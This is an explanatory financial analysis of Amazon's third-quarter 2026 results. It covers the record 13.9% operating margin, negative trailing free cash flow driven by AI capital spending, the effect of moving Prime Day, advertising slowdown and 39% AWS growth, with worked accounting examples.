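# Amazon's third-quarter 2026 results: record operating margin, 39% AWS growth and negative free cash flow

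## What Amazon reported, and the terms needed to read it

Amazon.com, Inc. is an American retail and technology company based in Seattle. Jeff Bezos founded it in 1994, and Andy Jassy, who had run its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), became chief executive in July 2021. On 29 October 2026 the company published its results for the third quarter, which runs from July through September. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $201.9 billion and operating income of $28.1 billion, or 13.9% of sales, the highest percentage in its history. AWS sales grew 39.3% from the same quarter of 2025, their fastest growth in nearly five years. Over the twelve months through September, however, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations generated in cash.

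### The three segments

Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, divides the company's operations into three segments: North America, International and AWS. The first two are much the same business in different places, selling goods to consumers through websites, apps and physical stores. They also sell Amazon's own devices, such as Kindle readers and Echo speakers, along with Prime memberships (a subscription that includes fast delivery and video), advertising space, and services to independent merchants. AWS rents out computing power, data storage, databases and artificial intelligence (AI) services to customers ranging from start-ups to government agencies, which use Amazon's machines on demand instead of buying their own.

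Independent merchants sell most of the items people buy in Amazon's stores. Their share was 62% of units in the third quarter of 2025, excluding Amazon's Whole Foods grocery chain (Amazon, 2025). Amazon is not the legal seller of these goods, so it records only its fees as sales. A $100 kettle from Amazon's own stock adds $100 to its sales, while the same kettle from an independent merchant adds perhaps $25 in commission, storage and delivery charges. A shift from one kind of sale to the other therefore changes reported sales even if shoppers spend the same amount.

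Amazon also breaks its sales down by type. Of its $180.2 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2025, online stores brought in $67.4 billion, services to independent merchants $42.5 billion, AWS $33.0 billion, advertising $17.7 billion, subscriptions $12.6 billion, physical stores $5.6 billion and everything else $1.4 billion. Amazon reports profit only by segment, so outsiders can see its advertising sales but not the profit it makes on them.

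The segments differ greatly in profitability. AWS supplied about 23% of net sales and about 63% of operating income in the third quarter of 2026, calculated from the reported figures.

### The headline figures

The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Amounts are in billions of dollars unless marked otherwise, and some segment figures do not add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

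| Measure | Period covered | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | July–September | 180.2 | 201.9 |
| North America sales | July–September | 106.3 | 112.9 |
| International sales | July–September | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| AWS sales | July–September | 33.0 | 46.0 |
| Operating income | July–September | 17.4 | 28.1 |
| North America operating income | July–September | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| International operating income | July–September | 1.2 | 1.6 |
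| AWS operating income | July–September | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Operating margin | July–September | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| Net income | July–September | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| Earnings per diluted share | July–September | $1.95 | $1.89 |
| Operating cash flow | Twelve months to 30 September | 130.7 | 168.3 |
| Free cash flow | Twelve months to 30 September | 14.8 | −42.4 |

Net sales is Amazon's term for revenue after returns and discounts. Operating income is profit before interest, investment gains and tax. It equals net sales minus operating expenses, which include the cost of goods and delivery, warehouses, technology, marketing and administration. Operating margin is operating income divided by net sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon earned 13.9 cents of operating income on each dollar of net sales.

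Net income is profit after interest, investment gains or losses, and tax, so it can move against operating income. Operating income rose by $10.7 billion this quarter, while Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) gives a 2.4% fall in net income. Net income fell mainly because the year-earlier figure included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Amazon's investments in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. That gain and some smaller items raised the third quarter of 2025 from $17.4 billion of operating income to $28.2 billion of income before tax. After $6.9 billion of tax, net income was $21.2 billion, still well above operating income. In the third quarter of 2026 net income was below operating income, as it usually is. Operating income is the better guide to how the business itself performed.

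Earnings per share is net income divided by the number of shares. "Diluted" means the count includes shares Amazon may still have to issue, mostly to employees as part of their pay.

Operating cash flow is the cash that the business generates before it pays for long-lived assets, such as data centers, chips and warehouses. Capital spending is the cash that Amazon pays for those assets. Amazon reports a net figure, after subtracting money received from selling old equipment and from incentives. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus this net capital spending. For the twelve months to September 2025, it was $14.8 billion ($130.7 billion minus $115.9 billion). For the twelve months to September 2026, net capital spending was $94.8 billion higher, or about $210.7 billion by calculation. Operating cash flow was $168.3 billion, which leaves the outflow of $42.4 billion that Amazon attributes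 primarily to investment in AI.

Free cash flow leaves out borrowing, repayment of debt, and the purchase and sale of securities, so it differs from the change in the company's cash balance. In the twelve months to September 2025, for example, free cash flow was positive, but Amazon's cash fell by $8.2 billion, largely because it put more money into securities than it took out. Free cash flow also leaves out equipment that Amazon has received but not yet paid for, because equipment counts as capital spending only when Amazon pays for it. The value of this unpaid equipment grew by $7.1 billion over the same twelve months.

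### One sale and one server

Profit and cash differ mostly because of timing. Two imaginary transactions, which ignore tax and interest, illustrate this.

Suppose Amazon sells a coffee machine from its own stock for $100 in September. The supplier charges $60 for it. Amazon also spends $10 on delivery and $15 on warehouse work and card processing, and the machine's share of technology, marketing and office costs is $8. The income statement, which is the account of sales, costs and profit, includes all of these amounts in September because the sale happened then. Operating income is the remaining $7, and the operating margin is 7%.

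The cash moves on a different schedule. The customer's $100 arrives within days, and Amazon pays the $33 of delivery and other costs at once, but the supplier's $60 bill is not due until November. The third-quarter cash flow statement therefore starts with the $7 of profit and adds the unpaid $60, giving operating cash flow of $67. Paying the supplier then reduces fourth-quarter operating cash flow by $60. Over the two quarters, profit and operating cash flow each total $7.

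With a server, the gap is far larger and lasts for years. Suppose AWS pays $300,000 for an AI server on the first day of a quarter and expects to use it for five years. The whole price leaves Amazon's bank account immediately and appears in the cash flow statement under investing activities, as a purchase of property and equipment. In the income statement, accountants spread the price over the server's useful life, and the portion they charge against profit in each period is called depreciation. If the portions are equal, depreciation is $15,000 a quarter.

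Say that customers pay $30,000 a quarter to use the machine, and that electricity and staff cost $7,000. The results, in thousands of dollars, would be these:

| | First quarter | First year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from customers | 30 | 120 | 600 |
| Electricity and staff | −7 | −28 | −140 |
| Depreciation | −15 | −60 | −300 |
| Operating income | 8 | 32 | 160 |
| Operating cash flow (depreciation added back) | 23 | 92 | 460 |
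| Purchase of the server | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Free cash flow | −277 | −208 | 160 |

The server earns an operating margin of about 27% from its first quarter, but after one year it has still used $208,000 more cash than it has brought in. Over five years, profit and free cash flow both total $160,000. But if customers stop paying after three years, or newer chips force the price down, the $300,000 has already been spent and the early profits will have overstated the server's return.

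A company that buys one such server every quarter would have four by the end of the first year. In the fourth quarter, they would produce $32,000 of operating income and $92,000 of operating cash flow, while the company would spend $300,000 on a new server. The margin would still be about 27%, but free cash flow for the quarter would be minus $208,000.

Amazon's real statements follow the same steps with more items. For the third quarter of 2025, Amazon started from net income of $21.2 billion and added back $16.8 billion of depreciation and similar charges, which reduced profit without using cash in that quarter. It also added $4.8 billion for employee pay in shares. It subtracted $10.1 billion of non-operating income, mostly investment gains that raised profit without bringing in operating cash, and added $10.1 billion of tax that it had charged against profit but did not yet have to pay.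 Changes in inventory, unpaid bills and similar items used about $7.3 billion, calculated from the other figures. That left operating cash flow of $35.5 billion. Purchases of property and equipment in the same quarter were $35.1 billion.

### Unaudited figures and figures outside the accounting rules

An outside accounting firm audits Amazon's accounts once a year, for the 10-K. The quarterly results are not audited, which is normal for American companies, and Amazon labels the financial tables in its quarterly releases "unaudited". Every reported figure in the headline table is unaudited, including the twelve-month sums.

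Most of those figures, including net sales, operating income, net income, earnings per share and operating cash flow, follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules. Operating margin is operating income divided by net sales. GAAP does not define free cash flow, and companies calculate it in somewhat different ways, so comparing Amazon's with another firm's requires checking both definitions first. Amazon stated in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that accompanied the results for the fourth quarter of 2025, that its results announcement included non-GAAP measures, and it attached an explanation of them.

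Amazon's releases include two other kinds of adjusted figure. The first is growth without the effect of exchange rates. Net sales rose 13% on that measure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 12% as reported. The second is profit without unusual costs. Operating income in the third quarter of 2025 was $17.4 billion after a legal settlement and severance costs, and Amazon calculated that it would have been $21.7 billion without them. The improvement in 2026 looks considerably larger when compared with the lower figure.

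### Three months and twelve months

The sales, profit and margin in Amazon's headlines cover July through September 2026, while the free cash flow figure covers the twelve months from October 2025 through September 2026. Because the periods differ, subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, as would saying that Amazon lost $42.4 billion in cash during its most profitable quarter.

A trailing-twelve-month figure is the sum of the last four quarters. Amazon's sales peak in the fourth quarter, when holiday shoppers pay at once but many suppliers' bills fall due later. Operating cash flow was $54.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from $35.5 billion in the quarter before. A twelve-month sum always contains exactly one holiday season, so it can be compared from one quarter to the next.

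This method reacts slowly and can hide a recent change. Amazon's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 imply free cash flow of about plus $16.0 billion, which is included in the total of minus $42.4 billion. The other three quarters, January through September 2026, must therefore have had a combined outflow of about $58.4 billion, which is larger than the headline figure.

Amazon also uses an annualized run rate, which is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. For AWS, it was $184 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The run rate is neither a forecast nor a record of a year's sales, and when sales are growing, it is higher than the total for the previous twelve months. A year earlier, AWS's run rate would have been $132.0 billion, while its sales over the previous twelve months were $121.9 billion.

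Amazon kept a record share of its sales as operating profit, yet it paid out far more cash than its operations brought in. This is surprising even allowing for the different periods the two results cover. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that investors were worried about how fast Amazon was using up cash and had been watching its earnings for signs that the spending on AI was starting to pay off. The server example shows how a record margin and negative free cash flow can occur together in principle. How this happened at Amazon depends on where the extra profit came from, what the company bought with the cash, and how much of that equipment's cost has yet to appear on the income statement.

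## Sales growth, the moved Prime Day and advertising

Amazon's net sales grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 20% in the second. Growth slowed mostly because Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale for Prime members, fell in a different quarter from the year before. AWS did not cause the slowdown. It supplied about $13 billion, or 60%, of the $21.8 billion increase in sales from a year earlier, while the rest of the company grew only 6%.

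### How much the calendar cost

In 2025 Prime Day took place over four days in July and counted entirely toward the third quarter. In 2026 it ran from 23 to 26 June, according to Modern Retail (2026), so it counted toward the second. The change applied in most large countries, including the United States. Amazon (2026) announced it in April with the first-quarter results and gave no reason. The reported reason is the men's football World Cup, which the United States, Canada and Mexico hosted from 11 June to 19 July. A mid-July sale would have overlapped with the semi-finals and the final, while the June sale overlapped only with group matches.

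The third quarter of 2026 therefore included almost none of Prime Day, while the year-earlier quarter included all of it. Amazon estimated that this reduced growth by about four percentage points, so growth would otherwise have been about 16% instead of 12%. Amazon (2026) had given nearly the same figure in its July forecast, explaining that it was based on growth with Prime Day excluded from both years.

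Amazon does not publish Prime Day sales, but this statement allows an estimate. If the third quarter of 2026 included no Prime Day sales, and its $201.9 billion in sales was 16% more than the 2025 quarter's sales without Prime Day, then those 2025 sales were $201.9 billion divided by 1.16, or $174.1 billion. Actual sales in the 2025 quarter were $180.2 billion, which implies that Prime Day added about $6.1 billion.

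The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes no Prime Day sales in the 2026 quarter. Amazon said "most large countries", so some countries presumably held the sale after June. If $1 billion of Prime Day sales remained in that quarter, the same calculation gives about $7 billion for 2025. The estimate also depends on rounding, since an effect of 350 basis points would imply roughly $5.5 billion and one of 450 would imply $7 billion.

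It is also unclear what Amazon counts as Prime Day's impact. Its two retail segments, North America and International, sold $147.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $1.6 billion a day, so four ordinary days would have brought in about $6.4 billion. The $6 billion estimate is therefore too low to cover everything customers bought during the event, and probably represents the extra sales above a normal week. Some shoppers also bought things in June 2026 that they would otherwise have bought in July, which lowered third-quarter sales further. If Amazon's estimate leaves out those purchases, 16% is still a little too low.

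### The second and third quarters together

Moving Prime Day into the second quarter raised that quarter's sales growth and reduced the third quarter's. If the 2026 event grew in line with the rest of the business, it brought in about $7 billion, and without it second-quarter growth would have been about 15% instead of 20%. This calculation depends on the uncertain estimate above.

Combining the second and third quarters removes the need to estimate the effect of Prime Day's move, because the combined period includes one Prime Day in each year. Sales from April through September rose 15.7%, from $347.9 billion in 2025 to $402.5 billion in 2026.

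The table applies this method to the main parts of the business. The first quarter of 2026 is the baseline because neither it nor the first quarter of 2025 included Prime Day. The last column is calculated from reported sales.

| Year-on-year growth | Q1 2026, without currency effects | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q2 and Q3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | 15% | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| AWS | 28% | 37% | 39% | 38% |
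| North America | 12% | 16% | 6% | 11% |
| International | 11% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Online stores | 9% | 15% | 2% | 8% |
| Advertising | 22% | 26% | 11% | 18% |

Total sales growth held up because of AWS. North America, International and online stores each grew about one percentage point more slowly than in the first quarter, and advertising growth slowed by about four points.

An unusually strong third quarter of 2025 could also distort the comparison, but sales growth that quarter did not stand out. Net sales grew 12% excluding currency effects in each of the second, third and fourth quarters of 2025, even though EMARKETER's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization* lists an extended Prime Day among the factors that helped Amazon beat third-quarter forecasts.

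### Currency effects

Amazon sells in euros, pounds, yen and other currencies but reports in dollars. Suppose a German customer spends €100 in each of two years, and the euro is worth $1.17 in the first and $1.14 in the second. Amazon records $117 and then $114, a fall of 2.6%. To remove the effect of exchange rates, Amazon recalculates the current year's sales at the previous year's rates.

Exchange rates took $0.9 billion off net sales in the third quarter of 2026, reducing growth by about half a percentage point. In July Amazon had expected a reduction of 0.8 points. In the first quarter, exchange rates had added $2.9 billion, raising growth from 15% to a reported 17%. The fall in reported growth from 17% in the first quarter to 12% in the third therefore includes a currency swing of more than two points, in addition to the effect of the Prime Day shift.

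Nearly all of the third-quarter currency effect fell on International, where sales rose 5% as reported and 8% without it. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's call with analysts, mistakenly gives growth of 6% in North America and 8% in International as figures that exclude the Prime Day shift. The 6% is North America's reported growth, and the 8% excludes only the currency effect. Both figures still compare a quarter that had almost no Prime Day with one that had all of it.

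Amazon has not divided the 400 basis points between its segments, but AWS has no Prime Day, so nearly all of the effect must come from the other two. Removing the estimated $6.1 billion from their combined sales in the third quarter of 2025 raises their growth in the same quarter of 2026 from 6% to between 10% and 11%, or to about 11% if currency effects are also excluded. Each of the two grew 10% or 11%, excluding currency effects, in the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

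### Online stores and groceries

Amazon's online store sales, which cover goods it sells online from its own stock, grew 2% to $68.5 billion. 鲍 noted that this was their slowest growth since early 2023. Prime Day's move distorted this figure more than those of the other store businesses, because a discount event mainly boosts sales of goods. Over the second and third quarters together, online store sales grew 8%, matching their currency-adjusted growth in each of the last two quarters of 2025.

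*Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) describes Amazon's non-cloud businesses as weakening. The evidence supports only a mild weakening in the stores, where growth was about a percentage point lower than at the start of 2026 and close to its 2025 pace. The drop from 15% to 2% in one quarter is weak evidence of a change in shoppers' behavior because the timing of the four-day Prime Day sale affects both figures.

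The number of items sold grew 15% in the first quarter of 2026, the fastest rate since the end of the pandemic lockdowns. Sales in the two retail segments grew only about 12% without currency effects, so the average item brought in less money. Growth in groceries and household basics, which have low prices per item, would have this effect.

Amazon (2026) said its gross grocery sales exceeded $150 billion in 2025 and called itself the second-largest grocer in the United States. Gross sales usually include the full price of goods that independent merchants sell, so this figure cannot be compared with net sales. On the October call, management said groceries and everyday essentials were growing three times as fast as its other retail categories. D'Innocenzio reported that executives credited faster delivery, including for perishable food.

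Amazon does not report net sales for groceries, so outsiders cannot convert that multiple into dollars. The multiple also implies that Amazon's other products grew more slowly than its store sales as a whole. If groceries and essentials made up a quarter of store sales and the total grew 9%, for example, they would be growing 18% and everything else, from clothing to electronics, only 6%.

Management argues that food brings in other business. Customers who buy fresh groceries with same-day delivery buy seven times as many everyday essentials as customers who don't, and they spend more than twice as much on non-grocery goods. These comparisons do not show that groceries caused the extra spending, because households that already buy most things from Amazon are also the most likely to try its fresh food. Amazon has not published a comparison of the same customers before and after their first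 grocery order, which would be a better test.

### Advertising

Advertising growth slowed even after the adjustments. Merchants and brands pay Amazon to place their products high in search results, show ads on other websites and apps, and run commercials on its video service. Advertising sales were $19.6 billion in the third quarter, up 11% as reported (Xinhua) and 12% excluding currency effects (Herrera).

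Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves*, compares this with growth of 22%, excluding currency effects, in each of the four quarters through March 2026, followed by 26% in the second quarter. Advertising sales also fell by $172 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, after rising by $2 billion between the same quarters a year earlier.

Prime Day matters a good deal to Amazon's advertising business because more people search for products and merchants compete harder for their attention. Management told analysts that Prime Day and other short-term factors took about 8.5 percentage points off the business's third-quarter growth. Adding those points back gives growth of 19% to 21%, depending on how currency is treated, which is slightly below the earlier 22%.

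This adjustment seems generous for two reasons. It covers not only Prime Day but also "a couple other timing factors" that Amazon did not name. It also fits poorly with the second quarter. An effect of 8.5 points is worth about $1.5 billion. If all of that revenue had moved into June, second-quarter advertising growth without it would have been about 17%, compared with the 26% that Amazon highlighted in July. Advertising revenue for the two quarters together grew 18%, or between 18% and 19% without currency effects. By that measure, advertising growth has slowed by three to four points since the first quarter.

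Amazon also expects slower advertising growth in the fourth quarter, "in the high teens" compared with 22% a year earlier. The summer Prime Day falls outside the fourth quarter in both years, so its move cannot explain the slowdown.

The cause of Amazon's weaker advertising growth is less clear. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reported weaker advertising growth than analysts expected that week, which may point to weaker demand across the industry. Growth rates also tend to fall as a business gets larger, and Amazon's advertising sales reached $78.0 billion over the twelve months through September.

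Herrera also raises the possibility that customers who use AI shopping assistants could miss Amazon's advertisements. An assistant can find a product without the customer opening Amazon's website or app, where the sponsored listings appear. In September Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its online store. Amazon has published no figures showing whether assistants have already reduced its advertising sales.

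## Where the record 13.9% operating margin came from

Amazon's operating income grew about five times as fast as its sales, which lifted its operating margin from 9.7% to 13.9%. More than half of that increase came from the absence of two unusual charges that had reduced profit a year earlier. Most of the rest came from AWS's growing share of sales, because AWS earns far more per dollar of sales than the stores do. Better margins within the individual businesses contributed least. Unless a source is named, the margins and contributions below are calculated from Amazon's reported figures, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

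### The two charges in 2025

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the US Federal Trade Commission's allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon deducted the whole amount from that quarter's profit, along with $1.8 billion it expected to pay in severance to employees whose jobs it planned to cut.

Adding back these charges raises that quarter's operating income to $21.7 billion, or 12.0% of sales. The charges therefore account for about 2.4 points of the 4.2-point increase in margin. The remaining 1.9 points, or 44% of the increase, came from improvement in the underlying business.

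The adjusted figure is the better basis for judging whether Amazon became more profitable, but the adjusted comparison includes the 2026 savings from a smaller payroll and leaves out the severance Amazon paid to get them. Large companies also face lawsuits and reorganizations fairly often, so over several years Amazon's actual margin will be lower than its adjusted one.

### AWS's larger share of sales

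A company's overall margin can rise without any of its businesses becoming more profitable, if the most profitable one grows fastest. In the third quarter of 2025, AWS earned about 35 cents of operating income per dollar of sales, North America less than 5 cents, and International about 3 cents.

| | Share of sales, Q3 2025 | Share of sales, Q3 2026 | Margin, Q3 2025 | Margin, Q3 2026 | Points added by the change in margin |
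|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 59.0% | 55.9% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 1.8 |
| International | 22.7% | 21.3% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.2 |
| AWS | 18.3% | 22.8% | 34.6% | 38.6% | 0.9 |
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 9.7% | 13.9% | 2.9 |

Amazon's operating margin would have been 11.03% if only the mix of its sales had changed. This figure is the sum of each segment's 2026 share of sales multiplied by its 2025 margin: 2.52 points from North America (55.9% of 4.5%), 0.63 from International and 7.89 from AWS. It is 1.36 points above the actual 2025 margin of 9.67%, and that difference is the effect of mix. Higher margins within the segments added the other 2.88 points, bringing the 2026 margin to 13.91%. Using the segments' 2026 margins instead changes the mix effect by less than 0.1 point.

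This calculation uses reported profit, which includes the two charges, and they account for most of the contribution from segment margins. The FTC settlement was charged entirely to North America, whose 2025 margin would have been 6.9% without it. Of the 1.8 points that North America added, 1.3 came from the settlement not recurring and only 0.5 from the margin rising from 6.9% to 7.7%.

Severance is harder to remove because Amazon said that it lowered the results of all three segments but did not give the amounts. The possible error is small. Assigning the whole $1.8 billion to each segment in turn gives the most extreme results, and the mix effect then ranges from 1.2 to 1.5 points, leaving 0.3 to 0.6 points for better segment margins. Once both charges are removed, AWS's larger share of sales therefore accounts for between two-thirds and four-fifths of the improvement.

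International's margin may not have improved. According to VectorShift's notes on the October 2025 earnings call, the segment's margin excluding severance was higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, when it was 3.6%. The 3.7% margin in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore at best slightly higher than the adjusted 2025 margin, and may be lower.

Prime Day's move to June also explains a small part of the mix effect. It took an estimated $7 billion of store sales out of the 2026 quarter. With those sales included, AWS would have supplied 22.0% of total sales instead of 22.8%, so the move accounts for about a sixth of the increase in AWS's share.

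### Warehouses and delivery

Amazon's management attributes the stores' better margins partly to savings in its warehouses. Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, told analysts in October that the cost of fulfilling each item was falling for a fourth consecutive year despite higher fuel and transport costs, according to 鲍. He credited robots with part of the decline. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, and during 2026 it doubled the number of robotic arms, such as Sparrow, which picks up individual products, and Cardinal, which lifts packages.

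In a letter to shareholders, Amazon traced the program behind its million robots to its 2012 purchase of the robot maker Kiva and described machines that store, pick, sort and move goods. The number of robots does not show how much money they save, and Amazon has not published their effect on its 2026 margin.

Its accounts for the first half of 2026 do allow a check on costs. Amazon reports fulfillment costs, which are mainly the cost of running warehouses, stores and customer service, separately from shipping costs. Dividing each by the number of items sold gives these changes from a year earlier:

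| Change per item sold | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfillment cost | −3.5% | −2.5% |
| Shipping cost | −0.6% | +1.9% |
| Both together | −2.1% | −0.4% |

The figures are approximate because Amazon rounds its growth in items and leaves out Whole Foods. They support management's statement about fulfillment, but also show that more expensive shipping had cancelled most of the saving by the second quarter.

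A lower cost per item does not necessarily raise the margin, because the average item now also brings in less money. The margin depends instead on logistics costs as a share of sales. In the first quarter, fulfillment and shipping costs fell from 37.3% to 36.8% of sales in the two store segments, while the segments' combined margin rose from 5.4% to 6.7%. Lower logistics costs relative to sales therefore accounted for about a third of the gain. In the second quarter, the cost share rose slightly, from 36.1% to 36.3%, but the margin still improved a little.

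A year earlier, the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives' *Amazon 3Q'25 Update* (2025) had suggested that further margin gains in retail might be harder to achieve. It compared growth in the number of items sold with growth in combined fulfillment and shipping costs. Costs almost always grew faster from 2015 until the third quarter of 2022, and the number of items sold has mostly grown faster since, but by late 2025 the two rates were close. In the second quarter of 2026 they were closer still, at about 17% for items and 16.5% for costs.

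### Advertising and office jobs

Advertising probably did more for the store margins than robots did. Showing a sponsored listing costs Amazon little once the website exists, so much of each extra dollar of advertising sales should become profit, which counts toward the store segments.

Excluding the FTC settlement, the two store segments earned $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $10.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of $1.8 billion. Advertising sales rose by $1.9 billion over the same period. If we assume that half of that increase became operating income, advertising would have supplied almost $1 billion, or more than half of the total gain. Its share of the underlying gain could be higher, because part of the $1.8 billion reflects the absence of severance costs.

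鲍 quotes Jassy, the chief executive, as saying on the October call that the retail business has a double-digit operating margin when advertising is included. The reported retail segments already include advertising, and their combined margin was 6.6%. Jassy's figure must therefore exclude some of the segments' costs, presumably those of newer ventures such as the satellite internet network Amazon Leo. Outsiders cannot check the figure without a list of the exclusions.

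Job cuts are the other likely source of savings. In October 2025 Amazon announced it would cut 14,000 corporate roles, about 4% of its 350,000 office staff. According to Media Confidential's *amazon crushes q3 expectations* (2025), Jassy said the cuts were meant to remove layers of management and speed up decisions, not to save money.

Amazon's combined expenses for sales and marketing and for general and administrative work barely grew, from $14.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $14.5 billion a year later. Sales grew 20% over the same period, so these expenses fell from 8.6% of sales to 7.2%. That drop of about 1.4 percentage points accounts for more than half of the increase in Amazon's operating margin between the two quarters. Part of the drop reflects extra sales from Prime Day and the growth of AWS, but restraint in hiring and pay probably helps explain why the expenses barely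 grew in dollars.

Amazon has not said how much the 14,000 cuts save. If each role cost $250,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, the saving would be $3.5 billion a year, or about $0.9 billion a quarter, which would add 0.4 points to the margin in the third quarter of 2026. The $250,000 is a guess, but 0.4 points is large compared with the 0.3 to 0.6 points that all the improvements in segment margins contributed. Amazon's total workforce rose from 1,578,000 in September 2025 to 1,595,000 in June 2026 despite the cuts, because most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery.

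### AWS costs

AWS sales grew 39% from a year earlier, while its operating expenses grew 31%. AWS earned about 49 cents of operating income on each additional dollar of sales, compared with an average of 35 cents per dollar in the third quarter of 2025.

Some of this improvement again comes from the absence of 2025's severance costs. If a third of the $1.8 billion fell on AWS, its 2025 margin would have been 36.5% without those costs, and the gain would shrink from 4.0 points to 2.2. The rest is consistent with Jassy's explanation in October. He said that AWS's long-established services, such as storage and ordinary computing, have high margins because the company has spent two decades learning to run them cheaply, and that margins on AI services are improving quickly.

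AWS's margin is also volatile. It fell from 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32.9% in the second. According to VectorShift's notes, management warned that the margin would continue to fluctuate as depreciation on AI equipment increased. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, AWS earned about 31 cents on each additional dollar of sales, so its margin slipped from 39.4% to 38.6%.

### How solid the record is

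Amazon's operating margin never exceeded 11.8% from the second quarter of 2024 through the fourth quarter of 2025, so the company is clearly more profitable now than it was then. The record 13.9% exceeds the margins of the two preceding quarters by much less.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America margin | 4.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
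| International margin | 2.9% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| AWS margin | 34.6% | 35.0% | 37.7% | 39.4% | 38.6% |
| AWS share of sales | 18.3% | 16.7% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 22.8% |
| Amazon's margin | 9.7% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

Amazon's operating margin rose from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, even though the margin fell in all three segments. AWS's larger share of sales added about 0.5 points, and the lower segment margins took away 0.3. AWS's share grew partly because Prime Day moved.

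Two other items distort the comparison between these quarters, in opposite directions. The second quarter's operating income included about $1.2 billion of one-off benefits. Without them, its margin would have been 13.1%, the same as in the first quarter, so at least one segment's underlying margin must have risen in the third. Stock-based compensation expense is seasonal. It fell by $1.4 billion from the second quarter to the third in 2024 and by $1.7 billion in 2025. A fall of $1.4 billion in 2026 would have added 0.7 points to the third-quarter margin, slightly more than the one-off benefits added to the second-quarter margin.

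Similar one-off benefits may have helped the third quarter. Amazon mentioned none when it announced the results, but its summary of the second-quarter results did not mention the $1.2 billion either. One possible source is energy derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of power or fuel, because a company may have to record a gain or loss when that value changes. In its July forecast for the third quarter, Amazon assumed that these contracts would have no effect, an assumption it had not included in its April forecast. A one-off benefit of about $0.5 billion would have been enough to lift the margin above the second quarter's reported 13.7%.

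Returning Prime Day to the third quarter would change both margins. How much depends on the event's profitability, which Amazon does not disclose. Discounts and promotion reduce the profit on Prime Day sales, while advertising revenue increases it. The next table shows the effect of moving $7 billion of sales from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at three assumed margins. The middle one, 7%, is close to the store segments' margin in the second quarter.

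| Assumed margin on Prime Day sales | Q2 without Prime Day | Q2 without Prime Day or one-off benefits | Q3 with Prime Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| 7% | 13.9% | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| 15% | 13.6% | 13.0% | 14.0% |

If Prime Day had stayed in July and its extra sales were about as profitable as the stores' other sales, the second quarter would hold the record. The third quarter would still have the higher margin only if those extra sales earned a margin above about 11%, or above about 2% if the one-off benefits are also removed.

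From April through September 2026, Amazon's operating margin was 13.8%, or 13.5% without the $1.2 billion of benefits. In the same six months of 2025 it was 10.5%, or 11.8% without the settlement and severance. The adjusted margin rose about 1.7 points, close to the 1.9-point gain for the third quarter alone, and Prime Day's date does not affect the six-month comparison.

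## Why AWS growth rose to 39%

AWS's year-on-year growth rate has risen for six quarters in a row. Amazon has kept adding data centers and chips, and customers have rented them almost as soon as they were ready. AI is the fastest-growing use of that equipment, though ordinary computing and storage probably contributed around half of the added sales.

### Yearly and quarterly growth

The last three columns of the table are calculations from reported sales. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

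| Quarter | AWS sales | Growth from a year earlier | Growth from the previous quarter | Increase from the previous quarter | Annualized run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 33.0 | 20% | 7% | 2.1 | 132 |
| Q4 2025 | 35.6 | 24% | 8% | 2.6 | 142 |
| Q1 2026 | 37.6 | 28% | 6% | 2.0 | 150 |
| Q2 2026 | 42.2 | 37% | 12% | 4.6 | 169 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.0 | 39% | 9% | 3.8 | 184 |

The $184 billion run rate is four times AWS's third-quarter sales of $45.98 billion. Sales over the twelve months through September were $161.4 billion. Sales over the next twelve months would match the run rate if they stayed at the third-quarter level, but would total about $229 billion if they kept rising 8.9% a quarter.

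AWS's quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 12% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8.9% in the third, but its year-on-year growth rose from 36.7% to 39.3%. This happened because year-on-year growth compounds the last four quarterly growth rates, and the 8.9% replaced a lower rate of 6.9% from the third quarter of 2025. The replacement raised the ratio of revenue to its year-earlier level from 1.367 to 1.367 × 1.089 ÷ 1.069 = 1.393.

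By the same arithmetic, AWS sales would have to exceed $49.6 billion in the fourth quarter for year-on-year growth to rise again, because they grew about 8% sequentially in the last quarter of 2025. Another increase of $3.8 billion would be just enough, even though sequential growth would slow to 8.3%.

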